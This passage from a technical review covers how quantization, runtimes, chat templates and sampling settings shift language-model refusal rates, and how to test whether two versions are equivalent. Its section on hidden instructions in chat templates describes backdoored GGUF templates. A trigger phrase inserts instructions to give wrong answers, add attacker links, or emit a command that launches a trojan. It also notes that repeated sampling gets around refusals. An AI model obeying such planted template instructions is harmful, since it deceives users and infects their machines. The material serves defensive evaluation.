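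Kaya then took the rounding error, the difference between the quantized and original weights, and made other versions of each model with errors of the same size. Three versions shuffled the error values within small groups of weights, three replaced them with random numbers, and one reversed the sign of every error. On Llama, the six random versions changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. Reversing the error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, and using half the error reduced it by 5.8 points, a little over half the reduction from the full error. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern with the signs of these changes reversed.

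The shifts are therefore real properties of particular files. They would recur whenever someone ran the same test on the same file, but another 4-bit file of the same model might not have them. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M produced neither, although an mlx-lm copy with the same 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen. An ordinary quality check would not find the affected files, because the half-error version of Llama predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. Six random versions are a small sample, and the three shuffled ones produced about half of Llama's shift on average, so some of that shift may come from the size of the error alone.

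Other apparent drift comes from the way researchers run and score the test. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Evaluation software usually processes prompts in batches, and how they are grouped should not affect the answers, but under LLM.int8() it did. For each of six models, rearranging the batches of a 500-question multiple-choice test changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantizing the model had. At 16 bits and under NF4, rearranging changed at most 0.6% of answers.

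This happens because LLM.int8() rounds the activations as well as the weights. Batch layout always produces tiny numerical differences, and rounding the activations makes some of them large enough to change an answer. As with Kaya's 8-bit copies, the effect on overall rates was small. For 35 of 520 harmful requests, reordering the prompts changed whether SmolLM2-1.7B refused, but 15 changed one way and 20 the other. In both orders, the 8-bit copy refused 9 to 10 points more often than the original.

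Refusal counts introduced a different error. The researchers first searched the start of each reply for phrases typical of refusals, a common shortcut that missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe or came after a long preamble. With a corrected search, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. Using the judgments of two human annotators, the researchers estimated that 2.6 of those points became harmful replies, about 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor caused harm, and the remaining 1.1 were still refusals that the corrected search had missed.

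So the loss at 4 bits was real, but only a little over half as harmful as the refusal count implied. This estimate is itself uncertain, because the annotators labelled only 100 replies and often disagreed. Models also differed widely from the average, and SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 points. Al Hakim and colleagues report a more extreme measurement error. An 8-bit method called SmoothQuant damaged Gemma 7B so badly that its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical, yet two automatic classifiers scored every one as harmful. Errors of a few points cannot account for the losses of 50 or 60 points that Kadadekar reports, but they could determine whether a copy's loss exceeds a 10-point threshold.

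### Stereotypes that refusal tests do not measure

A refusal rate can also stay stable without measuring the behaviour that matters. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compressed Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits per weight to about 1.1. The model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every compression level. It also gave the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions about social groups, and refused harmless requests about as often as before.

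Ferrara then asked open-ended questions in eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), a shorter article for general readers, gives the example of a landlord who asks about late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged. Such a question doesn't call for a generalization about either group. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers and found a stereotype in 23.8% of them at the 4-bit level, 26.7% at 2-bit and 26.6% at 1-bit.

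Quantization may not have caused any of this. Ferrara reports no 16-bit result for the stereotype test, so the original model may have given just as many stereotyped answers. The trend across the compressed versions depends on the judge. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller judge from the same family as the tested model, the rate of stereotypes rose from 4.2% to 7.8% as compression increased. Claude found far more stereotypes but almost no trend. Ferrara treats the trend as provisional, and in a further test of five model families, no change between 8-bit and 2-bit copies exceeded the statistical uncertainty.

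A separate test gives better evidence of harm at 2 bits. Claude judged 13.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's continuations biased at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits, and the rise was even steeper in the smaller judge's ratings. This test also lacks a 16-bit baseline. Ferrara's results are strong evidence that refusal tests do not measure open-ended bias, but much weaker evidence that compression increases that bias.

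Ferrara's files were less compressed than their labels suggest. The "4-bit" Qwen file averaged 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" one averaged 2.8. Gaps like these are one reason Ferrara wants regulators to require evaluations to state the precision tested.

### Why rounding would affect some behaviours more than others

Ferrara proposes that what matters is how firmly the original model holds to a behaviour. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers declining over going along with a request, measured in its raw scores, and let σ be the typical amount by which rounding shifts that margin. If the shifts are random, the chance that rounding reverses the decision is

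P = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each extra bit halves σ. Suppose σ is 1 at 4 bits. A refusal with a margin of 2 then has a 2.3% chance of flipping at 4 bits, 16% at 3 bits and almost none at 5 bits. With a margin of 0.5, the chance is 31% at 4 bits and still 16% at 5 bits. Safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests, so Ferrara expects wide margins there and narrow ones for avoiding stereotypes, which such training rarely targets.

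This would explain why refusals held up in a 27-billion-parameter model. It would explain their collapse in Kadadekar's 1-billion-parameter model only if small models refuse by much narrower margins, and Ferrara did not measure margins. The assumption that the shifts are random is also doubtful, because in Kaya's experiments the real rounding error pushed each model consistently in one direction, while random errors of the same size roughly cancelled out.

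Small margins are likely to matter at the start of a reply. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so if rounding changes the first word from the start of a refusal to "Sure", the rest of the answer tends to comply. Earlier research had found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. Kaya's results for Llama fit this, because Llama's shift disappeared when Kaya forced every reply to begin with "Sure, here is". The dangerous copies in Kadadekar's study also fit, because they had lost their usual refusal openings.

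None of these studies found an internal measurement that reliably identifies the dangerous quantized copies. Researchers can identify a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal, but in all of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies this direction remained almost the same as in the original. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved the activations along this direction as expected, but it also moved them in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

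Another possible cause is the sample text that guides AWQ, GPTQ and importance matrices. People usually choose text that preserves general ability, such as code and ordinary conversation. If the weights behind some safety behaviour are rarely active on that text, the quantizer may not protect them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the default mlx-lm method uses no sample text and still produced both shifts Kaya found.

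Al Hakim and colleagues tried protecting those weights directly. They used harmful requests and a set of stereotypes to estimate which weights mattered most for safety and fairness, kept the top 60% at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic rose from 24.7% to 89.1%. But only 31.9% of the unquantized model's replies were safe, so the method did much more than prevent damage, and it is unclear why. The method also gives up most of the memory savings, since the weights still average 11.2 bits each.

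### Which copies are close to the reference

The evidence is strongest for Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M files of models with up to about 7 billion parameters, tested on single harmful requests in English. Their refusal rates can reasonably be expected to fall within about 3 percentage points of the reference checkpoint's. The evidence for LLM.int8() and FP8 is nearly as good for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Below 2 billion parameters, the evidence is weaker, as the 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B shows, although that copy erred towards refusing too much.

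Q4_K_M is probably close to the reference checkpoint too, though there is less evidence than such a popular format warrants. Kadadekar rejected one file in six, and Kaya tested only two models, both quantized without an importance matrix, so the result may not apply to files made with one.

The method name alone is a poor guide to whether an AWQ or GPTQ file preserves the original model's refusals. Some copies of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models matched the original in English, but refusal rates fell by 12 to 16 points in copies of Mistral 7B and by far more in copies of smaller models. Each AWQ or GPTQ file therefore needs its own test. Any file at 3 bits or below also needs one, even though Ferrara found that refusals survived compression to about 1 bit in Qwen3.6-27B and reported a similar result for Gemma-4-31B at 2 bits. Those two results are encouraging for larger models, but they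 come from a single study. None of these experiments covers models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Refusing a plain request in English is also the easiest behaviour to preserve. The evidence does not justify assuming that a 4-bit copy matches the reference in Korean or Arabic, under jailbreaks, or in open-ended answers about social groups, and these studies did not test long conversations or tool use. A quantized copy with the same refusal rate as the reference may still refuse different requests. In Kaya's tests, Q4_K_M barely changed the overall rates but changed the verdict on 12% to 16% of the prompts.

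## The runtime, chat template and sampler settings as part of the model

Two people can run the same quantized file and get different answers to the same question. The weights only turn a sequence of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Other software builds the prompt, splits it into tokens, limits how many tokens the model reads, and picks the next token from the scores. A change in any of these steps can change whether the model refuses, so a safety result applies only to the combination of weights, software and settings that was tested.

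### From a conversation to tokens

The chat template comes first. It receives a list of messages, each labelled with a role (system, user or assistant), and returns a single piece of text. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with loops and conditions. A simple one does this:

```
for each message in the conversation:
    write the marker for its role
    write the message
    write the end marker
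write the marker that opens the assistant's turn
```

If the system message is "Answer briefly" and the user asks how tall Mont Blanc is, the model reads one continuous text: a marker for the system message, "Answer briefly", an end marker, a marker for the user's turn, the question, an end marker, and a marker for the assistant's turn. The model continues this text, and the runtime shows the continuation as the answer.

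Model families use different markers, and a model depends on the ones it was trained on. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* cites earlier research, ChatBug, in which models given the wrong format complied with requests they would otherwise have refused. Even a correct template can change the model's input between runs. Llama's default template includes a date, which Kaya had to hold constant to make runs comparable.

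Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), a self-published study, attributes much larger differences to templates. It compared quantized GGUF files in Ollama with 16-bit weights in two servers, vLLM and TGI, using three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Safety scores differed between runtimes by 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model, and were lower in vLLM than in Ollama even though vLLM ran the unquantized weights. Scores on knowledge tests differed by only 4 to 8 points.

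Banterhearts attributes the safety gap to differences between the chat templates in the GGUF files and those in Hugging Face's tokenizer files. This is plausible because vLLM and TGI agreed on 95.7% of answers, and rounding to 8 bits usually changes refusals very little. But the template, precision and runtime all changed together, and the automatic safety scores agreed poorly with an AI judge.

If the user provides no system message, the template or runtime may insert a default one, and its wording affects how often the model refuses. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Ariel Fogel and colleagues put safety instructions into both the system prompt and the template of one model per family. Refusals of jailbreak prompts rose by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered every harmless question. A test with such instructions would therefore overstate the safety of a copy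 that runs without them.

The tokenizer converts the finished text into a list of tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word, part of a word or a marker. A pre-tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, and no token can span two pieces. One pre-tokenizer might split "2026" into single digits while another keeps it whole. If a runtime cuts the text differently than the developer did in training, the model still answers, but from a sequence of tokens that was rare or absent in its training data.

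The tokenizer's effect is hard to isolate in practice. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran 16-bit versions of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five frameworks. With randomness turned off, Llama 3.2 1B's scores in Ollama differed from the reference by an average of 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tokenization, template handling and the conversion to GGUF could each have contributed, and the researchers could not separate them. Prompt handling alone can have nearly as large an effect. LangChain, which adds its own prompt formatting, shifted the same model's scores by 0.049 with the same weights and engine.

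The tokens must then fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can work with at once, including its answer. The window's size often depends on the user's computer. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory, 32,000 up to 48 GB, and 256,000 above that. Ollama's *FAQ* instead gives 4,096 tokens for everyone. The default rose from 2,048 to 4,096 in version 0.6.7, according to tidely's *ollama*, a code update for software that connects to Ollama. Docker's *Configuration options* says that Docker's tool for running models defaults to 4,096 tokens with llama.cpp, but to the longest context the model was trained for with vLLM.

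A context window that is too small can make a working model look broken. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* reports that glm-ocr, a model that reads text from images, returned nothing at Ollama's default of 4,096 tokens. The documented environment variable for raising the limit had no effect, so the writer had to find another way to raise it.

Long conversations and agent tasks reach the runtime's context limit, and if the runtime makes room by dropping the oldest text, it may drop the safety instructions too. Safety tests made of one-line requests never reach that limit, so they can't detect this problem.

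### The same weights in different runtimes

Runtimes also add numbers in different orders to gain speed, and this can change the result because computers round after almost every addition. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one comes next, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

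*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five runtimes with Hugging Face's Transformers library, using five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters at 16 bits. The researchers always chose the highest-scoring token, kept the hardware the same, and applied the chat template themselves, which ruled out template differences. Even so, scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.5% in Transformers to 61.9% in Ollama for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 84.2% to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

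Rounding probably explains little of Ollama's gap, because llama.cpp, the program inside Ollama, also used 16-bit GGUF files and came within 0.3 points of the reference on both models. The researchers traced the differences between runtimes to default settings for processing the scores, which a user can correct, and to numerical drift from speed optimizations. Ollama's defaults are the more likely cause of its gap.

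The choice of runtime can affect safety as well as accuracy. On JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between runtimes. This result covers one model, but readers of a published safety score usually cannot check for such an effect. Pape and colleagues identified 200 inference engines, searched about 35,000 machine learning papers, and found that the papers rarely reported the engine used.

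Default settings make the differences larger. Masoudian and colleagues tested Hugging Face's "pipeline" tool, a wrapper around the same model in memory, and found that it matched the reference exactly when both used identical settings without randomness. When each used its own defaults, 19 of 33 comparisons differed significantly. For Ollama, the number of significant differences rose from 20 with identical settings to 27 with defaults. They estimate that the framework accounts for about 39% of the variation under default settings. The rest comes from random sampling and the defaults, both of which an evaluator can control.

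### Sampler settings

The sampler receives the scores and returns one token. Its main setting is the temperature, T, which determines how strongly it favours high scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the sampler picks that token with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry", which has a score of 4, or "Sure", which has a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks "Sorry" 88% of the time and "Sure" 12% of the time. At 0.5 the probabilities are 98% and 2%, and at 0 the sampler always picks "Sorry". The top-p setting keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given total. With top-p at 0.85 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" reaches the total alone, so the sampler never picks "Sure".

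A model that refuses a prompt 88% of the time will probably pass a test that samples one response, but a user who sends the prompt five times has a 47% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this matters. Four models answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and an AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five runs.

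| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Labels changed between runs even at temperature 0, partly because the model's answers changed. Qwen2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of small numerical differences when the server processed requests in batches. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

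Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, so these changes do not mean that a higher temperature made the models more harmful on average. Larsen suspects, however, that some of the answers at 1.0 were just less coherent. Many of the unstable cases were requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should do. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the share of requests whose result changed at all across the 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. The remaining cases still matter if an attacker can keep trying. Among requests that a model fully complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts was two.

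Other studies differ on whether a higher temperature makes models more or less harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that Llama-based models were always more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but found no clear effect for Mistral-based ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into compliance, but a single example could be due to chance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier evidence that changing sampler settings can substantially raise the rate of harmful answers, and proposes a sampling method that keeps refusals stable at high temperatures.

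Quantization and temperature might also worsen each other's effects on safety. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six AI judges assessed about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

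Raising the temperature mostly made individual decisions less stable. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly.

The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly no worse than the sum of their separate effects. If quantization alone raised attack success by 5 points and temperature alone by 4, both together would be expected to raise it by about 9 points or less. Prasad and Pal's index of the excess ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where positive values mean that the combination was worse than the sum. This is reassuring, but they did not test GGUF files, and Kadadekar found much larger losses with AWQ, which shows that the effect of quantization varies greatly between models. Companies that host models may also apply the wrong sampler settings without users' knowledge.

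### Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker can also change a template to make a model misbehave. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the method in July 2025. The attacker edits the template in a GGUF file so that it sometimes adds an instruction to the conversation, then uploads the file again. The model receives the instruction as part of its system prompt, while the user sees nothing unusual in the chat window. The attacker doesn't need to do any training or change the weights. Pillar Security also warned that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

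Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, measured how reliably this works on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their altered template added a hidden instruction only when the user's message contained a specific ordinary phrase. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, both with and without the phrase. When the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. If either the phrase or the altered template was missing, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of normal on average.

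In another test, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the link without both the phrase and the altered template.

The study tested only three of its 18 models on all four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). For those three, success rates on the other runtimes differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. This makes sense because every runtime applies the template before the model starts computing.

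The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of cases. Qwen3-8B did so in 19%; in the other cases, it mostly ran out of tokens or concentrated on the user's task rather than refusing. *BadTemplate* (2026), by a different group, also planted instructions in templates without any training, to corrupt classification tasks.

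A behavioural test can find such an instruction only if it happens to include the phrase, because without the phrase the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the original. Quantization attacks, by contrast, leave some trace in the numbers. But anyone can open a template and read it, which nobody can usefully do with eight billion weights.

A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the developer's own. But many organizations legitimately customize their templates, so a difference does not prove tampering, and Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical on a large scale. They suggest that registries scan for suspicious combinations, such as a condition on the user's words followed by a new system instruction, although a careful attacker could disguise these. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 distinct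 templates among them, few enough for people to review them all. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the researchers' test uploads.

By November 2026 attackers were using the method on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF repositories, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the finding, because one person can download a file several times and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

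Two of the repositories came from the account Mir2k. Each contained a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer, placed after the weights in a part of the file that runtimes never read. The altered template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Loading the model was harmless by itself. The other three repositories, from the account timdedid, had templates with instructions for agents to download and run a script.

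The Mir2k files had clean templates when they appeared on 22 and 24 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The account replaced both templates on 26 November. An evaluator who downloaded either file on the 25th would have tested a template without the instruction, and readers would have applied the result to whatever the repository contained later. The hidden program was already there, but testing the model's answers could not have revealed it.

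Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. An identical copy of one timdedid file was still available from Ollama's registry that day, with 173 downloads.

Known cases are rare. Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*) and found about one malicious repository in 45,000. But the tool looks for suspicious templates and extra data without running the model, so it could miss a well-disguised template and provides no evidence about behaviour hidden in the weights.

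### What an evaluator should record

An evaluator should state the configuration and give the file's hash so that others can tell whether a safety result applies to their own copy. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so in practice any change to the file changes the code. Many of the settings that affect behaviour are outside the GGUF file, so the hash doesn't cover them.

| What to record | Does the GGUF file's hash cover it? |
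|---|---|
| Weights and quantization type | Yes |
| Tokenizer and pre-tokenizer | The stored data, but not the runtime's code for applying them |
| Chat template, and any date it inserts | The template in the file, but not the date or a replacement template |
| System prompt | Only a default written into the file's template |
| Runtime and its version | No |
| Context length used, and how the runtime shortens long inputs | No |
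| Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, output limit and seeds | No |
| Hardware and batch size | No |
| Scoring method, including any AI judge's version and settings | No |

The record should also include the repository and its revision, so that others can find the same file after an update. Safetensors models store the template in a separate file, so a hash of the weights doesn't cover it. A hash of a GGUF file likewise misses any template, system prompt or sampler settings that the repository supplies in separate files for Ollama. An evaluator can avoid these omissions by saving a separate hash of the template and the exact text that reached the model for one sample conversation. The template hash could also go into a signed manifest.

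Larsen's published configuration lists the versions of vLLM and its supporting software, the graphics card, the batch size and all the main sampler settings, and states that no system prompt was used. For the chat template it gives only "Model default". A repository's owner can change that default at any time, so the entry doesn't identify which template was used.

A matching hash shows that two people have the same file, which is how KIberblick recognized the malicious copy on Ollama. It doesn't show that the file is safe or even works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized files in public registries that don't function at all.

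The evaluator must also decide which settings to test. Masoudian and colleagues recommend turning off randomness when comparing runtimes, because this removes sampling noise. But most users will run the runtime's default settings, so a test meant to describe their experience should use those settings and ask each question several times.

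## How much testing supports a claim that two versions behave alike

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to a reference checkpoint and to a 4-bit copy, under identical settings, and gets these invented results:

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 880 | 40 |
| Reference complies | 30 | 50 |

The reference refuses 92% of the requests and the copy 91%. Whether the evaluator can say that the two behave alike depends on how large a difference would matter, which has to be decided before running the test.

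### Finding no difference is not evidence of equivalence

Most comparisons test only whether chance could explain the gap. Both versions received the same requests, so the 930 on which they agreed don't show which one refuses more. If neither did, each of the other 70 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 40 to 30 or worse against the copy would occur about 14% of the time. This is McNemar's test, in the one-sided form that *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends for compressed models. Since 14% is well above the conventional 5% threshold, the loss is not statistically significant.

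A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a difference, so this result isn't evidence that the versions are equivalent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test can show that two refusal rates differ by less than a margin, the largest difference the evaluator will accept, but no test can show that they are exactly equal. The method comes from drug research, where it can be used to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. In a refusal test, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 20 extra compliant replies per 1,000 harmful requests. The evaluator has to judge whether that is acceptable, because it can't be determined statistically.

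The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. One test must rule out that the copy is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For paired answers, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((churn − d²) / n)

where d is the difference between the two rates, n is the number of requests, and churn is the share of requests whose outcome changed. In the example, √((0.07 − 0.0001)/1000) is 0.0084, or 0.84 points. The interval is −1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.84, which runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points. The copy therefore passes with a margin of 3 points but not with a margin of 2. At 2 points the evaluator has shown neither that the copy is equivalent nor that it is worse.

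*Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of quantized models, fixed a margin of 3 points in advance and used three verdicts: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. Fixing the margin first matters because anyone can find one that fits once the results are in. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, so it claims only to have excluded effects of that size or larger.

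### Equal scores with different answers

The one-point drop in the example comes from 70 changed outcomes. If b of n requests change for the worse and c for the better, the net change is (b − c)/n and the churn is (b + c)/n. When b and c are equal, the score stays the same, however many outcomes changed.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in compressed language models. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy moved by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Wrong answers that became right largely offset right answers that became wrong. A model's right answers usually lead the alternatives by a wider margin than its wrong ones do, so they change less often. In a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 70B, 3.8% of the right answers changed and 9.5% of the wrong ones did. On a question with four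 options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, or somewhat better.

Outcomes can change between two versions without the model getting worse, so an evaluator needs to know the direction of the changes as well as their number. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same unquantized model twice with the same command, 1.3% of outcomes changed, and switching the software or hardware changed 2.4% to 2.8%. They also compared two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. One changed 8.7% of outcomes with no loss of accuracy. The other, which used 8 bits only for the attention calculation and its stored values, changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

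Another reason to report new and lost refusals separately in a safety test is that they cancel in the average but can differ in seriousness. A new refusal to write an insulting poem doesn't make up for a lost refusal to help with a weapon.

### How many paired items an equivalence test needs

Lakens gives a formula for planning an equivalence test. For paired right-or-wrong answers and no true difference, it becomes

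n = (z₁ + z₂)² × churn / m²

where m is the margin. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the versions really are equivalent, z₂ is 1.282. The more familiar value for 80% power is 0.842, but a TOST can fail at either end of the margin, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% at each end.

With 5% churn and a margin of one point, the evaluator needs about 4,300 items ((1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.05 / 0.01² = 4,282). Doubling the margin to two points cuts this to about 1,070, because the number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. If the copy were truly half a point worse, the evaluator would need about 12,400 items to show that the loss was under one point.

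Refusal tests are usually much smaller. With 500 prompts and 14% churn, about what Kaya measured for Q4_K_M, the 90% interval for the difference in refusal rates extends 2.8 points either way, even if the two measured rates are identical. Such a test could support a claim of equivalence within 3 points, but not within 2.

### What published claims of negligible loss report

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, published in August, examined how often claims of equivalence meet this standard. Singh first collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and its quantized copy on one task, from public records of individual answers. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. (Taking the ratio within each comparison first gives a lower median, 3.85.)

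The two versions had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of them. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

The comparisons come from two sources: the archive of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and Red Hat's evaluations of its own quantized models.

| | Community copies of 2023-era models | Red Hat's copies of Llama 3.1 |
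|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a difference can be both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. Red Hat's newer copies changed far fewer answers, but most of the evaluations were still inconclusive, partly because many were small. For example, 1,311 of the comparisons came from MMLU, a knowledge test that is split into 57 subjects in the records. Neither source is a random sample of quantized models.

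Singh then audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, or nearly so. Seven came from research papers, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from software vendors' documents. Singh excluded one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. Three sources had published individual answers for some tasks, but none had done so for the tasks its claim covered, so outsiders cannot calculate the churn or run a paired test for those claims.

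Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed numerically. Four lacked basic figures such as a baseline score, and the AWQ paper's claim concerned image captions, which get graded scores instead of right-or-wrong marks. Singh found that ten of the other 11 were tested on enough items to support a 2-point margin. The exception was the GPTQ paper's claim, which was tested on 1,838 items when an estimated 2,010 were needed. Singh treated it as borderline because no source reported its churn, and a slightly lower estimate of churn would have reversed the result.

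These requirements are too low for an equivalence test, because Singh's formula uses 0.842 for z₂. With 5% churn and a one-point margin, it gives 3,091 items, and a TOST of that size has only 60% power. That many items is enough to show only that a copy is not worse by the margin or more, which takes just one of the two tests. For equivalence, Singh's figures should be about 39% higher. The GPTQ paper then falls short even with the lower-quartile estimate of churn, which requires about 1,890 items. The other ten claims still have enough items.

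Singh does not call any of the claims false, and a large enough evaluation can still fail the test. The audit has its own weakness, because language-model agents extracted the claims and Singh resolved their disagreements without a second person checking the work.

In a separate experiment, Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ on four models and two benchmarks, quantizing each model five times with each method and changing only the sample text. In five of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the better-scoring method depended on which sample was used. On maths problems, the two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.58 points apart but differed on 17.7% of items. When one such file scores higher than another, the difference may come from the sample text rather than the method.

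Singh released a free toolkit, flipeval, that runs these calculations, and recommends five steps:

- declare a margin
- run the paired equivalence test at that margin
- report churn beside the net change
- compare the number of items used with the number required
- publish the individual answers

The number of items required depends on churn, not difficulty. With the corrected formula and a 2-point margin, MMLU, with typical churn of 14.0%, needs about 3,000 items, while GPQA, a harder science test with typical churn of 4.8%, needs only about 1,040. These benchmarks all measure capability, so an evaluator planning a refusal test has to measure churn on refusals first.

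### What each measure can detect

Because large paired tests take effort, people often rely on cheaper measures of similarity.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | A badly damaged file | Changes that cancel out |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Shifts in the model's probabilities on a given text | Whether the shifts change any answer, and for better or worse |
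| Churn | Changed outcomes behind equal scores | Whether the changes do harm, unless counted by direction |
| Direct safety test | Lost refusals or harmful replies on the tested prompts | Other prompts, languages and settings |

Perplexity depends on the average log-probability a model gives to the actual tokens in a text. Suppose the reference gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, while the copy gives both 0.20. The product is 0.04 in each case, so both versions have a perplexity of 5, although their probabilities differ for both tokens. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization errors looked much like symmetric noise in the log-probabilities, and such noise leaves perplexity unchanged.

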